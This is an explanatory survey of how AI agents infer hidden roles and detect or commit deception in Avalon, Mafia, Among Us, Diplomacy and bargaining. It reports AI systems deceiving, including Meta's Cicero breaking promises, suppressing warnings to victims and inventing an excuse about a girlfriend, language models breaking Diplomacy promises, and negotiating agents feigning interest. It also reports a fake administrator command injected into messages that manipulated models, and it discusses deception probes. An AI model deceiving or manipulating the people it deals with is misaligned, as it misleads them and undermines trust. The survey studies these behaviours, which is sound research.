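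Tracking possible pairs of spies is better than giving each player a separate suspicion score. If spies always sabotage and you learn for certain after the failure that A is loyal, only BC and BD remain, so B must be a spy. You could not infer this from the separate scores of 0.6, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.4.

Some loyal players also have something to hide. One of them, called Merlin, knows who the spies are. If the loyal side wins three missions, a spy called the Assassin can still win the game for the spies by naming Merlin. Merlin therefore has to guide the others without appearing to know too much.

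### DeepRole

Serrino, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues built DeepRole, an early program that plays Avalon in this way (*Finding Friend and Foe in Multi-Agent Games*, 2019). It keeps a probability for each of the 60 possible assignments of roles to the five players, and updates these probabilities with Bayes' rule after every proposal, vote and mission. It gets the likelihood of each action from a strategy that it calculates by repeatedly simulating the game and shifting towards actions that would have done better. Neural networks estimate each side's chance of winning from later positions, because the whole game is too large to search.

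The calculation treats each player separately, so it can leave some probability on impossible role assignments. For example, if a two-player mission fails, either member could be loyal, but not both, because DeepRole assumes that loyal players on a mission vote for success. DeepRole therefore sets the probability of any assignment that contradicts the record to zero.

DeepRole learned entirely by playing against itself, then joined games with people on a website. When it played with four people, its side won 60% of 80 games. A person in the same seat won 48% of the time. DeepRole did better both as a loyal player and as a spy, though with so few games the size of its advantage is uncertain. It neither read nor wrote messages, while the people could chat freely, so proposals, votes and mission results evidently contain a lot of information about who is on which side.

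### Adding what players say

A program can treat a statement as evidence, as it does a vote, by estimating how likely a player in each role would be to make it. "I'm loyal" doesn't help, since everyone says it. An accusation is more useful if spies and loyal players tend to accuse different people. But listing every possible remark and calculating its probability is hard, so newer agents use language models to interpret the conversation.

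The *MINDGAMES* competition included Secret Mafia, a version of the game Mafia, also known as Werewolf. Two of the six players are mafia, who secretly eliminate others at night. During the day, the survivors talk and vote on whom to remove. Several teams divided their agents into parts. One part extracted events and claims from the conversation, another estimated the players' roles or recorded who sided with whom, and a third decided what to say and how to vote.

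This structure helped only if the model could use it. One team added memory and deduction to a model without further training, and the model's win rate fell from 25% to 16.7%. After the team trained the model on examples from a stronger one, the same design had a win rate of 45%. Improvements also helped the villagers, who have to work out who is on their side, more than the mafia, who already know. One team raised its win rate as villagers from 16% to 60%, while its win rate as mafia stayed between 88% and 96%.

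Some mafia agents revealed their teammates because their private reasoning ended up in their public messages. Teams fixed this with a separate program that passed on only the text meant for other players. Several teams also found that their models tended to avoid outright lies.

The competition's rankings are a poor guide to which agents were best at deceiving or detecting. The top-ranked small agent made an error in only 4 of its 130 games, while its opponents made errors in 129. An opponent's error ended 61 of the games. These lasted fewer than three turns on average, instead of the usual 8 to 12, which left little time to infer anybody's role.

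### Hiding a role without lying

*Inferring Latent Intentions* (Quan, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) studies a word game in which players may not lie. Five of the six players receive the same word, such as "banana", and the spy receives a similar one, such as "apple". Nobody knows at first whether they are the spy. Each player describes their word in one sentence, and then everyone votes on whom to eliminate.

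A spy who suspects that the others have a different word can give a description that fits both words, such as "it is a fruit". This gives the others no evidence about who the spy is, just as a step that is equally likely under two goals gives an observer no evidence about which goal an agent is pursuing. The spy can do this only after inferring the others' roles and its own.

The researchers compared three kinds of agent. The first went straight to describing and voting. The second inferred every player's role, including its own, before doing so. The third also guessed the other side's word and used a theorem prover, a program that checks logical arguments, to test which descriptions were consistent with its own word. Each kind played 240 games as the spy, and they won 9.6%, 13.8% and 17.1% of them, respectively.

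The difference between 23 and 41 is unlikely to be due to chance, but the smaller differences could be. The comparison also favours the most elaborate agent, because each kind played only against the other two. The models, such as GPT-4o, are old. Still, the results suggest that inferring roles before speaking helps an agent conceal its own role, even when it can't lie.

### What impostors say in Among Us

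In Among Us, crewmates move between rooms doing tasks while one or more impostors try to kill them unseen. When someone finds a body, the survivors discuss what they saw and vote on whether to eject a player. The crew wins by finishing the tasks or ejecting every impostor. The impostors win once there are as many of them as crewmates. A player's claim about where they were is still cheap talk, but others may have seen something that contradicts it.

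In *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems*, Milkowski and Weninger (2026) ran 1,100 games in which Llama 3.2 played every role, and used another language model, Gemini, to classify roughly 35,000 statements. About 98% were directives, which try to get others to do something, such as check a particular room. Statements of fact, including denials and excuses, made up only 1.7% of what impostors said and 0.5% of what crewmates said.

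Gemini labelled 91% of the statements it examined for deception as equivocation, meaning vague language that misleads while remaining technically true, and only 2% as outright falsehoods. Neither kind predicted who won. Crews won more often when they ejected more players, but how much they talked made little difference.

Milkowski and Weninger interpret the vagueness as a low-risk form of deception that training for truthfulness does not prevent. However, equivocation was also the most common label for crewmates, who had no role to hide, so the vagueness may come from using a small model. The researchers also found more equivocation in games with more ejections and interpreted it as a response to suspicion, but those games have more meetings and so more talk of every kind.

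### Measuring deception through beliefs

Mirakhor (2026), in *Towards Socially Intelligent Multi-Agent Systems*, measured whether other players believed an impostor, which classifying the impostor's words doesn't reveal. In the study, 21 language models from seven families played 8,718 games of AmongUs-X, a version of Among Us. At every meeting, each agent stated how likely it thought each other player was to be an impostor, once before the discussion and again just before the vote. An impostor's deception score is the average fall in the crewmates' suspicion of it, so a drop from 0.4 to 0.3 gives a score of 0.1.

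In an earlier version of the game, agents described rooms they had never visited, reported rumours as things they had seen, and sometimes confessed to murder. Mirakhor's AmongUs-X therefore keeps a record of what each agent has seen, separate from what it has heard. It also gives impostors an alibi and three prepared lies to choose from, and makes agents rewrite statements that break certain rules. With these checks on speech, 55% of impostors' statements contained a deceptive alibi, compared with 18% without them.

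When playing against copies of itself, every model had a negative deception score, from −0.005 to −0.167. Crewmates were on average more suspicious of the impostor after the discussion than before. Impostors still won some games, because they can win by killing efficiently or, in this version, by surviving until time runs out.

Mirakhor then had different models play each other and rated them by their wins. The table shows how closely these ratings matched other measures of skill.

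| Rating | Skill | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| As crewmate | Accuracy of beliefs about who is an impostor | 0.81 |
| As impostor | Deception score | 0.22 |
| As impostor | Killing crewmates and surviving | 0.47 |

Two other ways of calculating ratings from wins matched the deception score no better. Mirakhor concludes that ratings based on wins miss deception by impostors. The problem is real, because an impostor that hides until the end wins without changing anyone's beliefs. But there are several reasons to think that the study overstates it:

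- A negative score does not mean that an impostor's lies failed. Crewmates also share true observations during the discussion, which would raise suspicion even if the impostor said nothing. A lie that limited the damage would still get a negative score. The program also warned listeners when it detected a false claim about location.
- Killing crewmates and surviving is almost the same thing as winning, so some correlation between them is inevitable.
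- In the games between copies of the same model, Mirakhor describes the relation between impostors' wins and deception scores as essentially flat. The published figures for the 21 models give a correlation of about 0.65. This may only mean that crews which are bad at detecting impostors are both easier to beat and slower to become suspicious, but the relation is not flat.

The number of impostors also had a large effect on who won. In games between copies of the same model, crews won 92% to 94% of the time against one impostor, but only 46% when four crewmates faced two impostors. Llama 3.2 3B was the worst model at detecting impostors, yet it had the highest win rate as an impostor, 60%, because the crewmates it played against were copies of itself.

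Mirakhor also says that "detection is solved", but this holds at most for the games with one impostor. In the harder games, with five crewmates and two impostors, the crewmates' beliefs were about as accurate as a fixed guess. Their average accuracy score was 0.776, and a crewmate who gave each of the other six players a one-third probability of being an impostor would have scored 0.778 at the start of the game.

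### Looking inside the model

An agent may not act on the suspicions it states, especially if it is an impostor keeping up a pretence. For the 11 models with public weights, Mirakhor also asked the model whether each player was the impostor and recorded the probabilities it gave to "yes" and "no" as its next word. In games between different models, these probabilities and the stated beliefs were both well calibrated, meaning that about 70% of the players rated at 0.7 were impostors. But a model that gave every player the same probability could also be well calibrated, so this doesn't show that the models could tell players apart.

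An activation probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to recognise a pattern in a model's activations, the numbers the model computes as it reads and writes. The pattern might, for instance, distinguish deceptive answers from honest ones. In principle, a probe could separate an impostor's deliberate vagueness from a weak model's ordinary vagueness, which may look the same in a transcript.

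A deception probe needs correctly labelled examples, which are hard to get. If researchers label everything an impostor says as deceptive, the probe may learn to detect that the model was told it is an impostor. It would then identify roles perfectly in the game but might miss a model that decided to deceive without being told to. A probe that detects false statements could still miss a spy who says only true things, and it would not reveal the purpose of the deception.

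False alarms are also a problem when deception is rare. Suppose a probe catches 95% of deceptive statements and wrongly flags 5% of honest ones. If one statement in twenty is deceptive, half of the flagged statements will be honest. Probes also require access to the model's activations, which a developer has but another player normally does not, so a player who meets an unfamiliar agent in a game or a market still has to rely on what it says and does.

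## Promises and betrayal in Diplomacy

In the board game Diplomacy, seven players each try to take over a map of Europe. Unlike players in Avalon and Among Us, who hide which side they are on, Diplomacy players all know that the others want the same thing they do. They hide their next moves, and they spend much of the game making promises about them.

### The rules that matter

Each player commands the armies and fleets of one power: Austria, England, France, Germany, Italy, Russia or Turkey. Of the 75 regions on the map, 34 are supply centres, and a player who holds 18 of them wins outright. A turn starts with private conversations between pairs of players. Everyone then writes orders in secret, and they all take effect at once. A unit can hold its position, move to a neighbouring region or support another unit, even another player's.

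Equally strong sides usually block each other, so a player without help makes little progress. The number of supply centres is fixed, so the seven players cannot all gain, but any two can gain together at the expense of the rest. Each pair therefore has reasons both to cooperate and to compete. Their agreements are not binding, and players must allow for the chance that others "are not being honest, or that they may simply change their plans" (Brown, Dinan and colleagues, 2022, *Supplementary Materials for Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*).

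### Comparing a promise with an order

Diplomacy is useful for studying promises because the orders show what each player did. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues, 2024) gives an example. England has a fleet in Norway, and Germany has one in the Skagerrak, the water next to Sweden. England tells Germany that it could take St Petersburg from Russia if it were in Sweden next turn, and offers to support the move. Germany, which had planned to move to the North Sea, agrees to go to Sweden.

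| Germany's final order | What the comparison shows |
|---|---|
| Move to Sweden | Germany kept its word, and England persuaded it to change its plan |
| Attack England in Norway | Germany broke its commitment |
| Move to Denmark to defend against France | Germany broke its commitment, perhaps after an honest change of plan |

Detecting persuasion requires knowing the earlier plan, because Germany might have been going to Sweden anyway. The earlier plan could also help separate lies from changes of plan, as the private plans did in Shi and colleagues' games. But Wongkamjan and colleagues' measure of broken commitments compares only the message with the final order. They count even the move to Denmark as deception because England ended up with a false belief, although they accept that Germany may not have intended to deceive.

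### How Cicero works

In *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (2022), Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues at Meta introduced Cicero, the first AI agent to reach human level in the full game, including the conversations. An agent that learns only by playing against itself can become unbeatable at chess, but in Diplomacy it may develop habits that no human ally would understand. The researchers therefore used records of 125,261 online games to keep Cicero close to human play. About 40,000 of these games included conversations, totalling 12.9 million messages.

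In each turn, Cicero goes through five steps:

1. **Predict the other players' moves.** A neural network trained on the human games estimates what each player would normally do, given the board and the conversation. Cicero then adjusts this estimate towards moves that would benefit that player.
2. **Plan its own orders.** It looks for the best response to those predictions, with a slight preference for what a person would do after the same conversation.
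3. **Choose an intent.** An intent consists of Cicero's own planned orders and the orders it would like the recipient to give. For the recipient, Cicero picks whichever plausible move is best for Cicero.
4. **Write a message.** A language model with 2.7 billion parameters writes a message to fit the intent.
5. **Filter the message.** Several programs remove messages that are nonsensical, contradict the intent or would hurt Cicero's position.

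The first step combines human habit with self-interest. In simplified form:

P(move) ∝ P(a person would make this move) × exp(value of the move to that player / λ)

Suppose England promises to withdraw from the English Channel. People who write such a message withdraw 80% of the time and attack 20% of the time, and attacking would be worth 1 point more to England. With λ = 1, Cicero puts the chance of withdrawal at 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.2 × exp(1)) = 0.60. With λ = 0.5, which gives more weight to self-interest, the chance falls to 0.35.

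Cicero predicts a player's moves from what people usually do after similar messages and from what the player stands to gain. A promise therefore changes the prediction, but so does the temptation to break it. Cicero never classifies the message itself as true or false. In one of Bakhtin and colleagues' examples, Cicero plays France and offers England a truce. If England agrees, Cicero predicts an 85% chance that England will withdraw, and moves its own fleet back. If England's reply is hostile, Cicero predicts about a 90% chance of an attack. If England agrees but also asks France to vacate Kiel and Holland, Cicero moves the fleet but keeps its armies on the coast.

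To train the language model, the researchers had to label each human message with the moves it referred to. When a player lied, their actual orders would have been a misleading label, so the researchers used a second model to predict what each player would have done if the conversation had ended in agreement. They trained this second model without the 5% of turns that looked most deceptive, which they identified by calculating how likely a message such as "you lied to me last turn" would be on the following turn.

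Experts judged 93% of Cicero's unfiltered messages to be consistent with its plan, compared with 83% for a version that was given the board state but no intents.

### Results against people

Cicero played 40 games in an online league between August and October 2022, with five minutes of negotiation per turn. Its average score was 25.8%, against 12.4% for its 82 human opponents. It ranked in the top tenth of participants who played more than one game and won an eight-game tournament within the league. The researchers did not tell the other players that they were facing an AI agent, and nobody wrote during a game that they suspected it.

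These results show that the whole system worked, but not how much the conversations contributed. To find out, Wongkamjan and colleagues ran 180 games between copies of Cicero, in which three of the seven players could communicate. The most helpful form of communication added about 0.2 supply centres, which may have been due to chance, while playing France instead of Russia added 2.8. Cicero's strength therefore seems to come mainly from tactics. However, copies of Cicero may benefit less from talking than people do, because each already predicts the others well.

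### How a sincere promise ends in betrayal

Cicero recalculates its plan every time it sends or receives a message, and plays the last plan it calculated. Suppose Cicero, playing France, promises to support England's move into Belgium and plans to do so. Germany then proposes a joint attack on England. Attacking is now more valuable because Cicero predicts that Germany will help, so it changes its orders. A warning to England would make the attack less valuable, so the filter would tend to remove it, and England would probably hear only the promise.

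Cicero's promises have little effect on its own moves. When it chooses its orders, it adds 0.003 times the logarithm of the probability that a person would give them after the same conversation to their expected value. If people would break a promise a tenth as often as they would keep it, breaking it lowers this total by only 0.003 × ln(10), or about 0.007, compared with keeping it. If the values are shares of the final score, a gain of less than one percentage point is enough to justify betrayal. Cicero uses a larger weight than 0.003 when it predicts other players' moves, so the conversation affects those predictions more.

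Cicero also does not account for some of the consequences of betrayal. Bakhtin and colleagues note that it considers only how messages affect the current turn and does not model how they affect relationships over the rest of the game. Its promises about later turns are even less connected to its plans, because a model that imitates people produces the part of the intent that covers those turns.

### The dispute over Cicero's honesty

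Bakhtin and colleagues described Cicero as "largely honest and helpful to its speaking partners". The team, answering questions on Reddit as MetaAI_Official, acknowledged that Cicero may later choose a different move from the one it discussed, but wrote that it "does not intentionally lie in an effort to mislead opponents".

Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023), in *AI Deception*, disagreed, calling Cicero "an expert liar". Their main evidence is a game in which Cicero, playing France, agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea. It then told England it would defend England if anyone invaded there. Once England was convinced, Cicero told Germany that they were ready to attack. Park and colleagues argue that this was premeditated rather than a change of mind, because Cicero made its promise to England after planning the attack with Germany.

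The order of the messages rules out one explanation, that Cicero made an honest promise and later thought of the attack. But Cicero recalculated its plan at every message, so it could have dropped the attack while talking to England and returned to it afterwards. The promise may also never have corresponded to a plan, because an intent is a list of orders and cannot express a condition such as "if anyone invades". Only a record of Cicero's intents at each message could show which of these happened, and Park and colleagues worked from the transcripts.

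The two sides also mean different things by deception. The designers' claim is about intention, while Park and colleagues define deception as systematically causing false beliefs to achieve something other than truth, and do not require the system to have beliefs or goals. England's false belief helped Cicero win, so by this definition the case that Cicero deceived England is fairly strong.

The filters weaken even the designers' claim that Cicero does not intentionally deceive. Cicero predicts how other players would react to a message and discards it if their reaction would make its planned orders less valuable. This stops it from warning a victim about an attack. Cicero can therefore withhold its plans because the victim's ignorance is useful, even while every promise it sends matches its current plan.

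Park and colleagues also cite a plain falsehood. After a ten-minute technical failure, a player asked Cicero where it had been, and it replied that it was on the phone with its girlfriend. Intents cover only moves in the game, so they could not keep Cicero's small talk truthful.

Wongkamjan and colleagues provide the best evidence of how common such behaviour was. They ran 24 games in which two to four people played alongside copies of Cicero, and told the people in advance that they would face a bot. Players entered their planned orders before each negotiation, and marked their own lies and the messages they suspected were lies. A program extracted promised moves from the messages and compared them with the final orders.

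| | Cicero to people | Cicero to Cicero | People to Cicero | People to people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Messages | 6,960 | 13,319 | 5,151 | 2,276 |
| Broken commitments found | 53 (0.8%) | 77 (0.6%) | 63 (1.2%) | 35 (1.5%) |
| Lies, according to the sender | not recorded | not recorded | 273 (5.3%) | 45 (2.0%) |
| Suspected by a human recipient | 1,005 (14.4%) | not applicable | not applicable | 162 (7.1%) |
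| Success rate of persuasion attempts | 10.9% | 7.0% | 8.6% | 21.1% |

The published lie rates, 3.7% towards Cicero and 0.6% towards people, are percentages of all the messages that people sent. The table instead shows lies as a percentage of the messages sent to each kind of recipient. This makes the gap smaller, but people still lied to Cicero more than twice as often as to each other.

Cicero broke fewer commitments per message than people did, which supports "largely honest" better than "expert liar". But Cicero sent about twice as many messages per game, so the difference per player per game was small, with Cicero breaking about 1.3 commitments and people 1.4. The program used to detect broken commitments was also unreliable, since only about half of those it reported were real and it missed more than a quarter of the real ones.

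These figures cannot show whether Cicero ever planned a betrayal. They do suggest that it was no more treacherous than the people it played against, although its designers had hoped for better.

People nevertheless suspected Cicero twice as often as they suspected each other. They may have been wary of a bot, and Cicero sometimes mistakenly sent messages that contradicted its own plans. People's suspicions of each other were little better than chance. Of the 2,276 messages between people, recipients suspected 162, including five of the 45 lies. Picking 162 messages at random would have caught about three.

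### Detecting lies

A player's orders show whether they broke a promise, but only the player knows whether they intended to break it when they made it. In *It Takes Two to Lie* (2020), Peskov and colleagues therefore had players label each message as truthful or a lie when they sent it, and had recipients record whether they believed it. Over twelve games, players marked 842 of 17,289 messages (4.9%) as lies. Only 286 of these lies concerned moves, and the others included false excuses and pretended loyalty.

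Lie detectors face a trade-off between precision, the share of flagged messages that really are lies, and recall, the share of lies that they flag. The F1 score combines the two and is high only if both are. On one of the twelve games, Banerjee, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs are Superior Feedback Providers*, compared several detectors:

- Random guessing scored 0.09.
- The recipients themselves scored 0.25.
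- GPT-4 scored about 0.22 without help.
- GPT-4 scored about 0.30 when it revised a list of suspected lies from the older GPT-3, using written criticism of that list that it had also produced.
- A small neural network that Peskov and colleagues had trained on labelled lies scored 0.32.

GPT-4's criticism helped more than criticism from three expert players. However, the test used only 915 messages from one game, and the models date from 2023, so the result is a poor guide to what current models can do.

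People often spot a scam because the offer is too good to be true. *Should I Trust You?* (Wongkamjan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) turns this idea into a calculation. Suppose Germany asks England to send its fleet out of Norway against Russia, and promises to attack Russia too. England had planned to keep the fleet at home. The table gives invented values for each outcome, in expected supply centres.

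| | Germany attacks Russia as promised | Germany attacks Norway |
|---|---|---|
| **England sends the fleet away** | England 6, Germany 6 | England 3, Germany 8 |
| **England keeps the fleet in Norway** | England 5, Germany 5 | England 5, Germany 5 |

The method calculates three differences:

- **Bait** is what England gains by accepting if Germany keeps its word: 6 − 5 = 1.
- **Switch** is what England loses if it accepts and Germany betrays it: 6 − 3 = 3.
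- **Edge** is what a treacherous Germany gains if England accepts: 8 − 5 = 3.

The method is counterfactual because it evaluates orders that nobody has given. The estimates come from Cicero's value function, trained by reinforcement learning. A classifier then combines the three numbers with the wording of the message.

In a test on 1,000 messages containing 80 lies, the classifier flagged 20 messages, 19 of which were lies, giving it a precision of 0.95 and a recall of 0.24. When asked to judge the messages, Llama 3.1 8B flagged almost half of them with a precision of 0.095, hardly better than the 0.08 expected from guessing. It is a small model, so stronger ones might do much better.

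Most of the lies that the classifier missed contained no specific proposal, so it could not calculate bait, switch and edge for them. Its one false alarm was an offer from Germany to Russia, in which Germany kept its word although it could have gained by betraying Russia. The three measures capture the temptation to lie, which honest players can also face.

The classifier's precision fell to 0.73 on a larger collection of games between people and Cicero. The senders had not labelled their messages in these games, so reviewers compared proposals with final orders. The test therefore measured how well the classifier predicted broken commitments, whether or not they were lies when made.

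### Punishing agents that break agreements

A player who cannot recognise a lie in advance can still respond after a betrayal. Kramár, Eccles and colleagues (2022), in *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods*, tested this with agents that exchange formal contracts instead of sentences. In one version, two agents could agree not to attack each other on the next turn, and in another they could agree on the exact orders both would give. Each agent simulated how the game might continue under a contract and looked for contracts that would benefit both sides.

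When contracts were binding, agents that could negotiate won up to 2.5 times as often as otherwise identical agents that could not. Once agents could break their contracts, even simple "deviators" that did so won almost three times as often as agents that always kept theirs.

Retaliation largely removed this advantage. When most agents punished those that broke contracts, the simple deviators won less often than agents that kept their word. A deviator that could adapt to a population of punishers did best by breaking its agreements very rarely, and it still won slightly more often than they did. Since punishing also hurts the punisher, agents that kept learning might eventually stop doing it.

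An agent can also remember who has lied. *Richelieu* (Guan, Kong and colleagues, 2024) presents an agent that uses a language model to infer each player's current goals, then checks what the player says against them. It also considers similar situations from earlier games and keeps a credibility score for each player, which it updates by comparing statements with later actions. It gathers this experience by playing against itself, without records of human games, and Guan and colleagues report that it outperforms Cicero. Cicero's designers aimed for honesty, whereas Richelieu considers before replying whether it needs to deceive the other player.

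### Contests between language models

Cicero needed millions of human messages, but ordinary language models can now play the full game without special training. In *Democratizing Diplomacy*, Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2025) had each model play France in 20 games against six copies of a small model, Devstral-Small. OpenAI's o3 had the highest average score, narrowly ahead of Kimi K2, though newer models have since overtaken both.

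Most research on language models in Diplomacy concentrates on who wins and neglects the negotiations, as *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* (2025) points out. *DipLLM* (2025), for instance, adapts a small Llama model to the version of the game without messages. Duffy and colleagues, however, used GPT-4o to find promises in eight games per model and to judge whether the next orders kept them. The table shows the percentage of each kind of promise that the models broke.

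| Promise | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen3 | Mistral Small | Kimi K2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not to interfere | 10 | 25 | 23 | 30 |
| Not to attack the other player | 19 | 34 | 29 | 49 |
| To join an attack | 60 | 62 | 78 | 62 |
| To support a unit | 66 | 74 | 76 | 72 |

The average rate per game ranged from 35% for Gemini to 51% for Kimi. These figures are not comparable with Cicero's 0.8%, because that is a share of all messages, and most messages contained no promise.

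Duffy and colleagues suggest that the models understood the strategic drawbacks of keeping promises, keeping easy ones and breaking those that would restrict them most. Incompetence is at least as likely an explanation. A model can keep a promise not to interfere by doing nothing, whereas supporting a unit requires a correctly written order. Between 6% and 14% of the models' orders were invalid, and the models had particular trouble with support orders. The method counts a failure to act as a broken promise, so a model that tried to help but wrote the order badly could be recorded as breaking its word. GPT-4o's judgements also varied somewhat, with three runs agreeing on 84% of a sample of 50 messages.

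The models were also easy to manipulate. In another experiment, Turkey had to win over six hostile powers, all played by Mistral Small. Lies improved a power's attitude 11% of the time. Both lies and apologies worked better than reasoned argument. A fake command from an administrator, inserted into the message, succeeded 31% of the time. Other models may be harder to fool.

Staying on good terms with others may put a player at a disadvantage. When Duffy and colleagues removed the messages, o3's lead over Kimi grew from 0.65 points to 3.1. They suggest that o3, which the other players generally liked, had been reluctant to take territory from its allies. The lead would also have grown if Kimi had gained more than o3 from being able to talk.

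## Inferring preferences in bargaining

Diplomacy players hide their plans from one another. In bargaining, the offers are in the open and the preferences are hidden. A negotiator wants to know three things about the other side:

- its reservation value, the worst deal it would still accept;
- its priorities, meaning how much it cares about each issue, such as price, delivery or warranty;
- its deadline, after which a deal is no use to it.

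### Why negotiators hide what they want

Suppose the man selling his car would like to keep it until Saturday. If he hands it over today, he will have to spend $400 on a rental, so the least he would accept is $6,400 for a handover today and $6,000 for one on Saturday. The buyer would pay up to $7,000 to get the car today and up to $6,900 to get it on Saturday, because waiting would cost her $100 in taxis.

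| Deal | Seller gains | Buyer gains | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| $6,700, handover today | $300 | $300 | $600 |
| $6,450, handover on Saturday | $450 | $450 | $900 |
| $6,350, handover on Saturday | $350 | $550 | $900 |
| $6,050, handover on Saturday | $50 | $850 | $900 |

A Saturday handover is worth $300 more to the two of them together than the first deal, but they will find it only if one of them mentions the date. Once the seller explains how badly he needs the car this week, the buyer can pretend that waiting would cost her $350 and ask for that much off the $6,700. He still does better than in the first deal, but his share of the total falls from a half to 39%. If he also reveals that he would accept as little as $6,000, she can offer $6,050, and he would have been better off keeping quiet about both.

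Hiding a reservation price can also backfire, because two people who both exaggerate may walk away from a deal that would have suited them. Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, cite a 1983 proof by Myerson and Satterthwaite that this problem has no general solution. When both reservation prices are private, no procedure can secure every worthwhile deal if it must also leave both sides free to refuse, give them no reason to misreport, and run without a subsidy.

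Deadlines create the same dilemma. The seller is moving abroad on Sunday. A buyer who knows this can stall until Saturday night and then make a low offer, but one who doesn't may stall until Monday and lose the car. *The current state of automated negotiation theory* (2020) notes that estimating an opponent's deadline can show whether stalling will work.

### Estimating a reservation price from refusals

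When a seller refuses an offer, the refusal is evidence about his reservation price, the lowest price he would accept. Suppose a bicycle seller's reservation price is equally likely to be $60 or $80, and he refuses $70. A seller with a reservation price of $80 would refuse with probability 0.95, which allows for an occasional mistake. If a seller with a reservation price of $60 would refuse with probability 0.2, then by Bayes' rule the chance that the reservation price is $80 is 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.2) = 0.83. If such a seller would refuse with probability 0.8, because he is holding out for more, the chance is only 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.8) = 0.54.

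| How often a $60 seller refuses $70 | Chance of an $80 floor after one refusal | After two refusals |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.83 | 0.96 |
| 0.8 | 0.54 | 0.59 |
| 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The difference can change what the buyer should do. Suppose the bicycle is worth $85 to her and she can make one last offer, which the seller will accept if it meets his floor. Offering $80 gains her $5 for certain. Repeating her $70 offer gains her $15, but only if his floor is $60, so her average gain is $2.60 in the first row of the table and $6.90 in the second. She should therefore raise her offer in the first case and repeat it in the second.

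A seller with a reservation price of $60 has a reason to refuse an acceptable offer if they expect refusing to bring a better one. The more such sellers hold out, the less a buyer can infer from a refusal, and the buyer can't tell from one sale how common holding out is. A popular Bayesian method by Zeng and Sycara uses historical data to help estimate reservation prices, according to *Multi-Issue Bargaining With Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020).

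### Estimating priorities from bids

When a deal covers several issues, the other side's pattern of concessions is evidence of what matters to them. *Preference Estimation via Opponent Modeling in Multi-Agent Negotiation* (2026) builds on a Bayesian method that Hindriks and Tykhonov published in 2008. Each hypothesis about the opponent consists of a weight for every issue and a rating for every option within it, such as each possible handover date. The opponent's utility for a deal is the sum of the ratings of the options in that deal, each multiplied by the weight of its issue.

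The method also needs an assumption about how people bid, usually that a negotiator concedes at a roughly constant rate (*MCTS-based Automated Negotiation Agent (Extended Abstract)*, 2019). A bid that gives up a lot on one issue is then plausible only if that issue matters little to the bidder.

Suppose the seller first asks for the highest price and the latest handover. In his second bid, he keeps the price but gives up half of what he wanted on the date. The buyer considers two hypotheses, and expects the second bid to be worth about 0.9 to the seller, where the seller's ideal deal is worth 1.

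| Hypothesis | Value of the second bid to the seller | Gap from the expected 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Price has weight 0.8, date 0.2 | 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9 | 0 |
| Price has weight 0.2, date 0.8 | 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6 | 0.3 |

If the gaps follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.15, the bid is exp(−2) = 0.14 times as likely under the second hypothesis as under the first. If the two hypotheses were equally likely at the start, the bid raises the probability that he cares most about price from 0.5 to 1 / 1.14 = 0.88. Averaging the price weights under the two hypotheses, in proportion to their probabilities, gives an estimated weight of 0.73.

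The number of hypotheses grows quickly, since there are 120 ways to rank five issues by importance and 3.6 million ways to rank ten. Programs therefore use approximations or simplifying assumptions. *Unanimously acceptable agreements for negotiation teams in unpredictable domains* (2016) assumes that each issue contributes separately to how acceptable an offer is. *MCTS-based Automated Negotiation Agent* (2019) describes a simpler family of methods, which count how often each option appears in the opponent's bids. If the seller has asked for Saturday in nine bids out of ten, Saturday is probably important to him.

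The assumption of steady concessions fails in several common situations. A seller who holds firm all week and then cuts his price on the last evening has made a large concession on the issue he values most. In the example above, if the seller kept the date and gave up half of his price demand, the buyer would conclude with the same 88% confidence that the seller cared most about the date. Other negotiators concede only in reply to a concession, so their bids partly reflect the buyer's own behaviour. Issues can also interact, as when winter tyres are worth more with a handover in December than in May.

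Messages can reveal some of the preferences that bids leave out, and the 2026 method uses a language model to include those messages as evidence. But a seller who writes that the date is not negotiable may be bluffing, so the buyer has to discount the claim according to the seller's incentives, as with any other cheap talk.

### Feigned interest

A negotiator who knows that others infer his priorities from his bids can use those bids to mislead them. If the seller cares only about price, he can insist on a late handover for several rounds, then feign reluctance as he gives it up in return for $300. The buyer wrongly believes she has won a concession that mattered to him.

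In 2017, Mike Lewis and colleagues at Facebook trained AI agents to negotiate in ordinary English over how to divide a set of items, with each side's values for the items kept private. The agents learned first from dialogues between people and then by reinforcement learning, with points for the items they obtained. Without being programmed to do so, some agents feigned interest in an item that was worthless to them so that they could later "compromise" by conceding it.

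The researchers identified feigned interest from the dialogues and did not measure what the agent expected its partner to believe. An agent could learn the tactic because it had earned points, without any model of the partner's mind. The simulated buyers of Alon, Schulz and colleagues also feigned interest in an item they liked less, and they are clearer evidence of such a model because they explicitly calculated the seller's inferences.

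### The Yale tournament

Most research on language-model negotiators measures how much each side gets. Newsroom America's *Yale Analysis of 15,000 Simulated Negotiations Asks* (2026) reports that on 5 December 2026 Yale University's news roundup featured an analysis of 15,000 simulated negotiations among five leading models. The announcement did not name the models, but the figures match a tournament that Bergemann and colleagues, most of them at Yale, described in April.

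Each of the five models played both buyer and seller against every model, including itself, over the same 600 products. The seller posted a price first, and the two sides then had up to ten rounds to bargain. The models made offers through formal commands, separate from their messages, so it was always clear whether a price was a real offer. In 200 cases, the buyer's maximum was below the seller's minimum, so the right result was no deal.

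OpenAI's o3 did best as both buyer and seller. When a worthwhile deal existed, it took 47% of the surplus (the gap between the two reservation prices) as a buyer and 77% as a seller, and it closed the most deals. Gemini 2.5 Flash conceded fastest as a buyer, taking only 24% of the surplus, and closed the fewest deals. All five models are now old. The prompt also advised them to open aggressively and pace their concessions, so the results partly reflect how well each model followed this advice.

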